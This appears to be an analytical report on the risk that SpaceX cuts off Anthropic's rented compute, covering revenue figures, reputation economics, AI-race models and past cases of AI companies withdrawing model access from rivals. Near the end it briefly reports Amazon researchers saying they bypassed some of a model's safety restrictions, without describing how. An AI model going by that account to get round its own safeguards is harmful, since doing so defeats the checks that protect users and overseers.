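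Udinmwen's figure for Anthropic and Google together, more than half of SpaceX's revenue, looks too high for the third quarter. Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois* calculates that the entire AI division, including Grok, the social network X and the coding tool Cursor, provided 51.9% of revenue. Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* reports that SpaceX's second major customer accounted for 16.6%. With Anthropic's reported share, that makes 51.1%, but SpaceX did not name the customer, and Google's lease was not due to start until October.

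Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* reports that SpaceX expects its revenue to reach an annual rate of $100 billion in December, or about $8.3 billion for the month. Rent from Anthropic ($3.1 billion) and Google ($920 million) would make up 48% of that. SpaceX forecasts revenue of $33–37 billion for the first quarter of 2027, of which Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion, or 25–28%. SpaceX may therefore depend less on Anthropic just as it gains the right to give notice.

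For now, losing Anthropic as a tenant would be expensive for SpaceX. SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.8 billion in the third quarter. Without Anthropic's $5 billion it would have lost roughly $2 billion, because an idle data centre costs nearly as much to own as a busy one, since most of the money goes on the building and the chips. SpaceX is also spending heavily on new sites, and $16.4 billion of its $19.6 billion in third-quarter capital spending went to AI. Hargreaves Lansdown estimates that it will have to raise more cash within six months. SpaceX would have trouble explaining to lenders why it had cut off its biggest tenant.

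New York Times reports from November suggest that Musk cares about this money. IBTimes UK's account of them cites Morningstar analyst Nicolas Owens, who said SpaceX earns substantially more from renting out compute than from Grok. Around the time Musk renamed the engineers' chat group, he reportedly warned that anyone who wasted GPUs could be fired immediately. SpaceX ended its AI companions project in September and moved the engineers on another project, Digital Optimus, to work on Grok's core capabilities.

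Kitson (2026), in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*, interprets these changes as a choice of stable rental income over beating competitors. They are equally consistent with the company still trying to compete, since it moved engineers to its main model. The chat group's new name could have been a taunt to make the engineers work harder. The financial figures are better evidence of SpaceX's incentives than Musk's remarks to his staff are.

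Those figures make it hard to justify taking the machines back for Grok. Apart from the rent attributed to Anthropic, the AI division brought in about $2.5 billion in the third quarter, including revenue from Cursor, X and other tenants. To replace Anthropic's rent at full delivery, SpaceX would need an extra $9.3 billion in profit each quarter, nearly four times that revenue.

When the companies first signed, SpaceX had less to give up by renting out the machines. It had reportedly used less than half of Colossus's capacity in 2025. According to Tesla Mag, SpaceX described the deal in its prospectus as a way to make money from unused compute. SpaceX also acknowledged in the prospectus that it would have to balance the customer's needs against its own, such as training Grok 5.

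### What could make a cut-off profitable

Whether a cutoff is profitable depends most on how long it takes to find another tenant. In the $20 billion example, if SpaceX rented the machines to someone else within a week, the break-even diversion ratio would fall from 31% to about 7%, slightly above the 5% assumed earlier for Grok. SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it could easily redeploy the capacity, and it already rents to Google and to another AI developer, Reflection AI.

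SpaceX's plan to add ten gigawatts in 2027 makes this harder to predict. Hargreaves Lansdown estimates the cost at $30–50 billion per gigawatt, or $300–500 billion in total. If demand is strong enough to fill ten new gigawatts, another tenant would quickly take Anthropic's machines too. If demand is weaker, those machines would compete with SpaceX's new sites for tenants, and SpaceX would do better to keep Anthropic.

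Grok could also improve. If it became one of the two or three models that businesses normally compare, it would win a larger share of the customers who left Claude. A better Grok would also earn more from each chip, which would make SpaceX more likely to want the chips for itself. The same would be true if other developers dropped out of the market, even if Grok didn't improve.

SpaceX has some less obvious reasons to keep Anthropic as a tenant. SpaceX owns Cursor, which offers Claude to its users, so Anthropic could respond to a cut-off by withdrawing its models from Cursor. SpaceX would also lose the chance to rent Anthropic the further ten gigawatts that Musk says it may want. Anthropic will pay $3.1 billion a month for only part of the roughly three gigawatts that SpaceX expects to have at the end of 2026, so even one more gigawatt at similar prices would bring in over $1 billion a month,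 at least twice the $0.5 billion Grok gains in the example.

### Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic's three large cloud suppliers would each lose less rent per month than SpaceX would. The table spreads their minimum contracts evenly over the contract periods and keeps the example's other assumptions, with one idle month and $20 billion of lost sales. The last column adds the loss on their Anthropic shares if a cut-off reduced Anthropic's $965 billion valuation by a tenth.

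| Supplier | Average monthly rent | Break-even on rent alone | Break-even with loss on shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX | $3.1 billion | 31% | No known shareholding |
| Google | $1.3 billion | 13% | 77% |
| Amazon | $0.9 billion | 9% | 96% |
| Microsoft | $0.6 billion | 6% | Size of shareholding unclear |

Because Google owns shares in Anthropic, it would need to win more than three-quarters of Claude's lost sales to break even on cutting Anthropic off. Amazon would need nearly all of them. If Google had only rent to lose, it would need just 13%. It would then be a more worrying supplier than SpaceX, since its Gemini models would probably attract more of the lost sales than Grok would.

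Anthropic's agreements with the three cloud companies are mostly non-cancellable, so a supplier that stopped service without a valid reason could owe damages for years of lost capacity. The companies would also lose their fees on sales of Claude through their platforms. They handle nearly half of Anthropic's sales, so if the $20 billion of lost sales followed the same pattern, about $9.6 billion would have gone through them.

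Microsoft is the hardest of the three to assess. Because it also has a stake in OpenAI, it could profit when a Claude customer moved to ChatGPT, even if no customers switched to Microsoft's own models. *Passive Vertical Integration and Strategic Delegation* describes a similar effect, in which a retailer that owns a quarter of its supplier's profits earns money when the supplier sells to a competing retailer. But Microsoft could also lose its fees on Claude and part of the value of its shares in Anthropic.

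## Reputation as the enforcer of a promise

A court is unlikely to enforce Musk's July promise, but he could still have a good reason to keep it. SpaceX wants to rent compute to AI developers for years. If SpaceX cut Anthropic off in a way that hurt Anthropic badly, other developers would hear about it, and some would rent elsewhere or insist on a lower price. SpaceX might lose more from this than it gained from the cut-off.

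### How future business can make a promise hold

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the threat of losing future business is enough to make a seller keep a promise. They assumed that courts enforce no promises and that managers care only about money. A seller promises a high-quality product but can make a quick profit by delivering one that is cheaper to make. If it does, every customer finds out and stops trusting it. The seller therefore keeps its word only if its future profits from honest sales are worth more today than the one-time gain from cheating.

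Klein and Leffler found that even well-informed customers can believe a seller's promise only if they pay somewhat more than the product costs to make. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making the product as promised, the seller earns no profit from honesty and loses nothing when its customers leave. Adam Smith noticed something similar two centuries earlier, writing that goldsmiths and jewellers earned high wages because people trusted them with precious metals.

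SpaceX earns a high margin on Anthropic's lease, but it would lose little by cutting Anthropic off if another tenant quickly took over the machines. Its planned expansion in 2027 gives it a better reason to protect its reputation, since it will need large tenants for most of the new capacity.

The theory of repeated dealing reduces all this to one condition. A promise holds if:

one-time gain ≤ [d / (1 − d)] × yearly loss of future business

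Here d is the weight a company puts on next year's profit relative to this year's. If d is 0.9, the company values a dollar of profit next year at 90 cents today, and a dollar the year after at 81 cents. Suppose the company would gain 10 now by breaking a promise and lose 3 in every later year. It values those losses today at 2.7, 2.43, 2.19 and so on, for a total of 27. That is well above the 10 it would gain, so it keeps the promise. A less patient company, with d at 0.75, would value the same losses at only 9, so it would break the promise.

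The economist David Kreps used the same reasoning in a 1990 chapter on corporate culture. An online summary, *Kreps (1990)* (2016), describes a game in which a seller earns 1 each round by honouring a buyer's trust, or 2 by abusing it, after which nobody trusts the seller again. Abuse gains the seller 1 immediately but loses it 1 in every later round, so the seller stays honest if its discount factor, d, is at least 0.5.

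Kreps then asked what happens if each seller stays in business for only one round. Honesty can survive if sellers trade under a name that they buy from the previous owner and sell to the next. Abuse makes the name worthless, so even a seller who is about to leave will protect it, as long as it sells for more than the 1 that abuse would bring in. Musk made his promise personally, but SpaceX's good name is part of what its shareholders own, so they would want his successor to protect it too.

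The summary also lists weaknesses of the model, including that the good outcome depends on buyers expecting it. If they expect abuse instead, they never trust the seller, so it has no reputation to lose. A developer that already assumes SpaceX will cut it off would rent very little compute from SpaceX, so SpaceX would lose little by cutting it off.

### If the AI race might end

This calculation assumes that business goes on indefinitely, but some people in AI expect one developer to pull so far ahead that the others no longer matter. If the race has a chance h of ending each year, making later business irrelevant, the weight on next year's profits falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × (1 − h), because those profits count only if the race is still going.

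| Yearly chance that the race ends | Weight on next year | Value of future business | Does the promise hold against a gain of 10? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.90 | 27.0 | Yes |
| 5% | 0.855 | 17.7 | Yes |
| 10% | 0.81 | 12.8 | Yes |
| 15% | 0.765 | 9.8 | No |
| 20% | 0.72 | 7.7 | No |
| 33% | 0.60 | 4.5 | No |

With these example numbers, a supplier would break its promise once h passes about 15%. At that rate the race would last about seven years on average, longer than many people in the industry expect. A supplier that expected it to last three years would value its future business at less than half of what it could gain by breaking the promise. A supplier with more to lose each year would keep its promise at a higher h, but the value of future business falls quickly even when h is small.

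*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race to build a very powerful AI, with no future business after it. Chance determines how capable each team is, and each team chooses how careful to be. Care slows a team down, but the winner's AI either succeeds or causes a disaster, depending on how careful the winner was. Unlike ordinary companies, the teams also mind who wins, and the model includes this as a level of enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

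When the teams don't know how capable anyone is, they choose a level of care equal to μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1, where μ is how much capability matters compared with risk-taking, e is enmity and n is the number of teams. If μ is 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity lowers these chances to 0% and 60%.

Armstrong and colleagues studied carelessness, not sabotage, but enmity should affect both. A supplier that would see a rival's victory as a disaster might give up a lot of rent to prevent it. Musk's enmity towards Anthropic seems to have fallen since February, but it could rise again.

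*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models the race as a series of rounds. In each round, two teams choose whether to follow safety precautions, and they divide the market's profits according to how fast they develop. The race ends when a team has completed a fixed number of steps. If companies in such a race also made promises to each other, the promises would weaken as the last step approached, because the companies would have less business left to lose.

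Some experimental evidence suggests that a company's position in the race matters too. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This is weak evidence about whether SpaceX, which is behind Anthropic, would cut off its rival's compute, because the unsafe option in the experiment was to develop faster at greater risk, not to harm an opponent.

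### Will anyone gain a decisive lead?

How much weight to put on h depends on an unsettled dispute over whether AI development is a winner-take-all contest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that it increasingly resembles one, in which the first company to reach certain capabilities captures most of the rewards. If so, a supplier has less reason to worry about what customers will think of it in 2030.

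The lead has recently been hard to predict, which is some reason for doubt. In September 2025 Musk wrote that winning "was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic", according to the Star-Telegram. Ten months later he called Anthropic the leader. In May he had pointed out that his own AI company was three years old, Anthropic six and OpenAI twelve, which suggests he expected to have time to catch up. Anthropic evidently expects to need compute for a long time, since its minimum commitments to Amazon run until 2036.

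People who expect a decisive lead can reply that the race will change once AI does most of the research. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this period, which he calls the takeoff. It starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Along the way, research using the same amount of compute becomes ten times as productive. In his model, three competing labs finish the takeoff in 18 months, or in 69 months if a rule limits how much compute each lab can put into research.

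That difference could decide whether a supplier keeps its word. Suppose the takeoff has just begun and nobody will care about a supplier's reputation once it is over. In the earlier example, 18 months of lost business would be worth about 4, far less than the gain of 10. If the takeoff lasted 69 months, the lost business would be worth about 12, so the supplier would keep its promise at first. It would break the promise once fewer than about four and a half years remained. Customers who expected this would look for other suppliers even earlier.

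Gan presents his figures as an illustration. The 18-month figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His model doesn't include compute suppliers, which might have plenty of customers after the takeoff. But in his model a catastrophe would wipe out what every lab stands to gain, so h should include that risk as well as the chance that somebody wins. He also finds that no lab could get ahead if every lab published its discoveries immediately, which suggests that a supplier's reputation should matter more when ideas spread faster between companies.

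### When reputation works poorly

Customers can't punish harm they don't notice. Klein and Leffler assumed that every customer learns about cheating. They acknowledged that if customers were less well informed, the seller would gain more by cheating, so customers would have to pay more to keep it honest. If customers had only a one-in-four chance of finding out, the expected loss in the example would fall from 27 to about 7, and breaking the promise would be profitable. This problem is greatest with slow repairs, although SpaceX would presumably also gain less from them than from a shutdown.

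Customers can also blame a supplier that has done nothing wrong. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, considers a seller whose good products sometimes break. If customers left forever after every breakdown, no honest seller would survive, so in his model they leave for a while and then come back. The boycott has to last long enough to deter cheating. In the example, losing the customers' business would cost the supplier about 9.3 over four years and about 11 over five. Customers would therefore have to stay away for roughly five years, which a developer that needs chips this winter is unlikely to do.

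Reputation is weaker still if customers have nowhere else to go. If a shortage reduced the yearly loss from 3 to 1, future business would be worth only 9, and the promise would fail even with no chance of the race ending. Large tenants may already be close to this position. Musk says rents are falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs but rising, sometimes sharply, for large connected blocks, according to Teslarati's *Google wants more of SpaceX, reveals Elon Musk*. He also says SpaceX can open a data centre in eight or nine months, compared with about two and a half years for its competitors. He has an interest in making both claims, but if he is right, the developers that rent the most from SpaceX would find it hardest to leave.

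A supplier's temptation to break a promise also changes over time. Cabral illustrates this with a borrower whose investments pay well in some years and badly in others. Lenders can trust this borrower less, even if the average return is the same, because the borrower must prefer repaying in bad years too. Anthropic likewise needs SpaceX to keep its promise in the worst shortage, not just in an average year. If a shortage tripled the one-time gain to 30, SpaceX would break a promise it had easily kept until then. Cabral's lender responds by lending less in bad years. Anthropic could similarly rent less from SpaceX when compute is scarce, but that is when it most needs the machines.

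A reasonable-sounding excuse would also protect SpaceX's reputation. Google's lease has the same 90-day notice clause as Anthropic's, so Google would learn little if SpaceX used the clause to end Anthropic's lease and kept every machine running until the last day. Other developers might even approve if SpaceX said it was acting for safety reasons. They would think worse of SpaceX if it shut the machines down suddenly and then made customers a better offer on Grok.

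SpaceX would also have less to lose if it thought Anthropic was leaving anyway. According to Teslarati, the research firm SemiAnalysis said in November that Anthropic might not renew its contract for a cluster of about 50,000 Nvidia H200 GPUs. Musk expects Anthropic to stay and says Google is interested in renting more. If Google is still deciding, SpaceX has a reason to treat Anthropic well whether or not Anthropic stays, because Google would see how SpaceX treats a customer.

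### How Musk's companies have treated rivals

In July, Musk cited Tesla's patents, its Supercharger network and SpaceX's launches of competitors' satellites as evidence that he would keep his word. He added that even his worst enemies could attack him on X.

On 12 June 2014 Musk announced that Tesla would not start patent lawsuits against anyone who used its technology in good faith. According to MTLR's *Why Tesla Opened Its Patent Portfolio* (2014), he wrote that Tesla's real competition was the "enormous flood of gasoline cars" rather than the few electric cars made by others. He did not define good faith, and Fortune's *The one asterisk on Tesla's patent giveaway* (2014) noted that this left the company some leeway. A law journal note, *Biting the Hand That Feeds You* (2016), concluded that the pledge was probably not an enforceable contract but argued that courts should treat it as one.

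The written terms that Tesla now publishes are much firmer. They describe the pledge as irrevocable and legally binding on Tesla and its successors, and any company that buys the patents must make the same promise. But they cover only electric vehicles and related equipment, and a company loses its protection if it does any of the following:

- asserts a patent or other intellectual property right against Tesla, or sues anyone else over electric-vehicle patents
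- challenges one of Tesla's patents
- sells a knock-off of a Tesla product

A carmaker that relied on the pledge therefore had to give up suing Tesla for copying the carmaker's inventions. Tesla has acted on these conditions at least once, in 2023, when it sued Cap-XX, an Australian maker of energy-storage components, for patent infringement. *Patent Pledge and Technological Innovation* (Wang, 2025) reports that Tesla accused Cap-XX of breaking the good-faith condition in 2019 by suing Maxwell Technologies, which Tesla had recently bought.

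Wang also examined patents from 2009 to 2019 to see what the pledge had achieved. Later inventions that built on Tesla's became more similar to Tesla's own, but their number did not rise significantly. He suggests that the good-faith condition may explain this. Studies he cites found that follow-on inventions rose by 16% in Europe and 50% in the United States when patents were struck down altogether. The pledge, though real, gave competitors less than Musk's phrase "open sourced its patents" implies.

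**Superchargers.** Musk wrote in July that Tesla could have made its charging network a walled garden. The network was closed to other brands from 2012, when the first stations opened, until late 2021, when Tesla let them use some European stations. Ford and General Motors agreed in 2023 to adopt Tesla's plug, and their drivers gained access to many American stations the following year. Drivers of other brands generally pay more for electricity unless they buy a membership.

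Tesla had good commercial reasons to open its charging network. Wang points out that Tesla adds a margin to the electricity it sells and could gain a great deal of power over charging if its plug became the standard for every electric car. Federal subsidies for charging stations also required access for other brands. Rivals have still benefited, and Tesla has kept the network open.

SpaceX runs Starlink, a satellite internet service, and launches satellites for Starlink's competitors. When one of them, OneWeb, lost access to Russian rockets after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, SpaceX agreed within weeks to carry its satellites and launched the first that December. Amazon, which is building another competing network, bought three launches in 2023, and SpaceX flew all three in 2025. OneWeb kept its terms confidential, so outsiders can't check Musk's claim that SpaceX doesn't charge its rivals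 extra.

Musk bought Twitter, now called X, in October 2022. On 4 December, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he wrote that he had just learned that OpenAI was using Twitter's database for training and that he had paused its access. He said he needed to understand OpenAI's governance and revenue plans, and he gave no public date for ending the pause. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. He did not yet own a competing AI company, but he started xAI in 2023.

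Two weeks later, Twitter banned users from promoting or linking to their accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Mastodon and several other platforms. Users objected strongly, and the company withdrew the policy within about a day. Musk apologised and said it wouldn't happen again. But in April 2023, Twitter restricted posts that linked to Substack, a newsletter company that had just announced a competing service. It lifted those restrictions within days.

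These cases resemble renting out compute to different degrees.

| Case | Did supplying the rival use up something Musk's company needed? | Could the rival manage without it? | Resemblance to supplying compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patent pledge | No, any number of companies can use a patent | Usually | Weak |
| Superchargers | Only at busy stations | Yes, but with fewer places to charge | Moderate |
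| Satellite launches | Yes, the rockets could have carried Starlink satellites | OneWeb had few alternatives in 2022 | Strong |
| OpenAI's access to Twitter data | No, data can be copied | Yes, it had many other sources | Moderate |
| Ban on links to rivals | No | Yes | Weak |

The launches are the best evidence in Musk's favour. SpaceX helped a direct competitor that was in trouble and had few other options, and it used rockets it could have used itself. But a launch is over within hours, and SpaceX can't take a satellite back once it's in orbit. Anthropic needs SpaceX to keep supplying compute every day, so Musk would have many more chances to change his mind.

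In the three cases Musk describes most favourably, his companies also stood to gain from helping a rival. SpaceX was paid for its launches, Tesla earned money from charging, and a larger market for electric cars was in Tesla's interest in 2014. The managers in Klein and Leffler's model, who care only about money, might have done the same. The record is therefore reassuring about how Musk acts when supplying a competitor is profitable, as it currently is with Anthropic, but it is much weaker evidence of what he would do if it stopped being profitable.

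The Twitter cases are less reassuring, because Musk acted quickly and, as far as the public knows, without notice. They also fit the theory of reputation fairly well. Everyone could see the ban on links, and many users threatened to leave, so he reversed it almost at once. Few people objected when he paused OpenAI's access, since the harm was hard to see from outside and questions about OpenAI's governance sounded reasonable. If he cut off Anthropic's compute, citing safety, other developers would have to decide whether to believe him while still renting machines from SpaceX.

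## Cases in which AI companies cut rivals off

AI developers have cut off competitors several times since 2025. In the best-known cases they withdrew access to a model rather than to compute, which does less harm because a customer can often replace a model within days. The cases still help in judging what leads a supplier to cut off a competitor and how much warning it gives.

### Windsurf, June 2025

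Windsurf makes a program for writing code with the help of an AI model. Its users could choose among models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude. In early June 2025, days after Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, Anthropic withdrew nearly all the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 capacity it sold to Windsurf. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

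Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed that the expected purchase was the main reason. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said. He also said Anthropic was short of compute. Windsurf objected that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity, and warned that Anthropic's actions would harm other companies too.

Windsurf stopped offering the affected models directly to people on free plans and trials, and temporarily cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Users could still use Claude inside Windsurf through their own paid Anthropic accounts. Anthropic was evidently willing to let Windsurf's users have Claude, provided it did not have to reserve scarce capacity for a company that OpenAI might soon own.

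OpenAI's bid then failed, and Google and Cognition, another AI company, divided Windsurf between them, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*. VentureBeat reported that Windsurf restored direct access to Claude for paying users within weeks of losing it.

### How OpenAI and xAI lost Claude

On 1 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, shortly before the release of GPT-5, and Anthropic called this a direct violation of its terms of service. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard industry practice and improved safety, according to Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*. The Decoder, citing Wired, reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and handling of dangerous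 requests. Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests.

Five months later, in January 2026, xAI's engineers found that Claude had stopped responding in Cursor, the coding tool they used. They apparently had no warning. Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding* quotes an email in which xAI co-founder Tony Wu told staff that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against all its major competitors. Wu expected "a hit on productivity" but thought it would push xAI to develop its own coding products. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commonly forbid other labs to use their models, and finds it stranger that xAI had come to rely on a competitor's.

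In the same week, Anthropic blocked OpenCode, a coding tool that competes with Claude Code, from running on Claude's flat-rate subscriptions. Anthropic said such tools caused faults it could not diagnose. Users suspected that the real reason was cost, and one estimated that a $200 monthly subscription could easily buy more than $1,000 of use at the metered price. OpenCode does not build frontier models and could still buy metered access, so this was mainly a dispute about pricing. OpenCode responded with its own $200 plan and said it would work with OpenAI to support subscriptions to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

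### Distillation and no-competitor terms

Distillation is training one AI model on another's answers. A developer that wants a better coding model could send a stronger model 100,000 programming problems, keep the answers that pass automatic tests and train its own model to produce similar ones. This doesn't require access to the stronger model's internals, and it costs far less than paying programmers to write the solutions. Suppliers have trouble detecting distillation because the requests can look like those of any busy customer.

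Most developers therefore restrict distillation in their terms of service. Anthropic's commercial terms also forbid customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service", which includes training competing models without Anthropic's approval. State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026) calls this broader than the restrictions OpenAI and Google rely on, which concern model training. An engineer at a rival lab who asked Claude to fix a bug in a training program could breach Anthropic's terms even if none of Claude's answers went into the training data.

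Read literally, the terms would also cover many of Anthropic's own customers, since any company that sells a coding tool built on Claude competes with Claude Code. Anthropic has enforced them selectively. In 2025 Kaplan said Anthropic did not regard Cursor as a competitor and expected to work with it for a long time. The terms are also hard to enforce against a determined competitor. WinBuzzer's *xAI Reportedly Used Workaround to Train Grok With Claude Output* (2026) reports allegations that xAI continued to train on Claude's answers after January.

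### OpenAI and Cursor, August to December 2026

SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026. It wanted a coding tool that could compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026), and had already spent months training a model jointly with Cursor.

On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the end date. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It wrote that Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. State of AI identifies that violation as distillation. OpenAI also said it had a greater responsibility to control who used Astra, its most capable model,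 which it had not yet released.

OpenAI did not mention that Cursor competes with Codex. The consultancy IDC, in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), argued that the withdrawal would strengthen Codex and had turned access to models into a competitive weapon. OpenAI could have acted out of both competition and distrust. Musk's admission gave it a better-documented reason for distrust than Anthropic had with Windsurf, where the only reason was the prospect of an unwelcome owner.

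OpenAI said the 76 days between the announcement and the end date were the most notice the contract allowed. The contract also gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed hands. That limit may have been 90 days, because 12 November was exactly 90 days after SpaceX completed the purchase. The notice covered only the models Cursor already had, and OpenAI refused to supply any future ones, so Cursor faced losing Astra without notice.

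Cursor co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models handled about 5% of Cursor users' traffic. He also said Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" (The Indian Express, *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*, 2026). Musk wrote that he couldn't care less. Users who wanted OpenAI's models after November would have been able to connect their own OpenAI accounts or go through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud (International Business Times, *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*).

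The cut-off never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which by then had renamed the tool Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) says the agreement includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, and gives Grok Build access to the GPT-6 models, including Astra. Neither company published the price or explained how the protections work.

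OpenAI has not said why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats several guesses from TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to win OpenAI as a data-centre customer. OpenAI's notice led to three months of talks and a tighter contract. A notice from SpaceX to Anthropic could also start a negotiation, although Anthropic would have to negotiate while looking for hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

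### What set off the cut-offs and who paid for them

| Case | What the supplier withdrew | Notice | Stated reason | Customer's response | Substitutes | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and Windsurf, June 2025 | Most direct access to Claude 3.5 and 3.7 | Under a week | OpenAI's expected purchase, scarce compute | It was willing to pay | Gemini, users' own Claude accounts | Direct access back for paying users within weeks |
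| Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2025 | General use of Claude | None reported | Breach of terms | Testing rivals' models is normal | OpenAI's own models | Access for benchmarking and safety tests only |
| Anthropic and xAI, January 2026 | Claude in Cursor | Apparently none | Policy towards major competitors, according to Cursor | Lower productivity, but a push to build its own tools | Other models in Cursor | xAI's new owner, SpaceX, rented Anthropic compute in May |
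| Anthropic and OpenCode, January 2026 | Use of flat-rate subscriptions | None reported | Faults it could not diagnose | New paid plan, cooperation with OpenAI | Metered access to Claude | Block stayed in place, as far as reported |
| OpenAI and Cursor, August 2026 | All current models from November, future ones at once | 76 days for current models | Distrust of SpaceX | OpenAI's models were 5% of traffic | Users' own accounts, Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds | New agreement on 2 December |

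Windsurf and Cursor were acceptable customers until a competitor moved to buy them, and the actual or expected change of ownership led to their cases. OpenAI and xAI were competitors from the start, and Anthropic acted when it found their engineers using Claude or decided to enforce its terms more strictly.

New ownership does not always lead to a cut-off. Anthropic promised more compute for Claude in Cursor once SpaceX owned it, although by the reasoning Kaplan applied to Windsurf, Anthropic should have left. State of AI suggests two explanations. The first is that Claude is the most heavily used family of models in Cursor, so leaving would cost Anthropic a lot of revenue. The second is that Anthropic would be enforcing its terms against SpaceX, which rents it Colossus. Anthropic has not given its reasons. If the second explanation is right, Anthropic's dependence on SpaceX for compute already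 influences how it treats SpaceX in other markets.

The length of notice seems to have depended more on contracts than on goodwill. Cursor had a custom agreement with OpenAI and got 76 days, even though the heads of the two parent companies had just faced each other in court. Windsurf got less than a week from a supplier with no comparable grudge. Two cases are a small sample, but they suggest that Anthropic should rely more on the 90 days' notice in its contracts with SpaceX than on Musk's improved opinion of it.

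None of the suppliers seems to have suffered much for cutting off a competitor. Anthropic did it to three companies in eight months and angered many programmers when it blocked OpenCode. Yet in May 2026 Amodei said that the company had planned for tenfold growth and was seeing more like eightyfold. There was no visible boycott, although demand for Claude was strong enough that it could have hidden a loss of trust, and some customers may have started using several models as a precaution. SpaceX, by then xAI's owner, agreed to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic about four months after Anthropic had barred xAI's engineers. But SpaceX was a landlord that wanted the rent, so its decision is weak evidence of whether a tenant would forgive as quickly.

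### Why losing a model is different from losing a data centre

When Windsurf lost access to Claude, it could promote Gemini to its users immediately because Google was already running it. Programmers have favourite models, and a company that switches has to adjust its software and check that the new model does the job as well. But a model's owner can take on more customers if it has spare capacity. Compute is harder to replace, because a GPU that one developer is using full time is unavailable to everyone else. To replace SpaceX's compute, Anthropic would probably need more than half a million GPUs that nobody else was using.

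Anthropic also has more at stake than Cursor did. OpenAI threatened to withdraw models that handled a twentieth of Cursor's traffic, while SpaceX will soon provide perhaps a quarter to a third of Anthropic's compute.

A model's owner has a reason to refuse competitors because they might distill the model, but renting chips to a competitor doesn't carry that risk. Anthropic learns nothing about how Grok answers questions by running Claude on SpaceX's chips. A clause against building competing products would also make little sense in a compute contract with Anthropic, because Anthropic rents the machines to build models that compete with Grok.

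Kaplan's explanation for the Windsurf decision applies much better to compute. If it is odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, as he said, it is at least as odd for SpaceX to rent Anthropic the machines that keep Anthropic ahead of Grok. His other reason was scarce capacity, which Musk also cited in May when he warned that SpaceX might need Colossus back. Anthropic would find it hard to call either reason unfair, because it has used both itself.

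### The short record on compute

None of these five cases involved a supplier taking back a competitor's computers, and Anthropic's warnings to investors do not describe one either.

A compute supplier can also hurt a developer without cutting off its compute. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, and Anthropic turned them off for everyone. The order followed talks between officials and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Sherwood News. Amazon's researchers said they had bypassed some of one model's safety restrictions. Amazon competes with Anthropic but also profits from its success, so concern about safety is at least as plausible a motive as harming a competitor.

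A few years without a compute cut-off would be weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose ten contracts between competitors had each run for a year without one. If the real risk were 20% per contract per year, there would still be about an 11% chance of seeing no cut-offs, and at 10% the chance would be about 35%. The record would also be a poor guide to future years if the suppliers had mostly been unable to leave their contracts. Anthropic's agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft are largely non-cancellable, so the three companies' continued supply partly reflects those terms.

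SpaceX has had only a brief chance to cut Anthropic off without breaking their contract. The original three-month period in which it could not give notice ended on 3 August, and Anthropic published the amended terms on 26 October, so SpaceX may have been free to give notice for up to twelve weeks. Instead, it rented Anthropic more capacity and gave up its right to leave until January. That is mildly encouraging, but the price Anthropic was willing to pay more than doubled over the same few months.

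## What competition law forbids and allows

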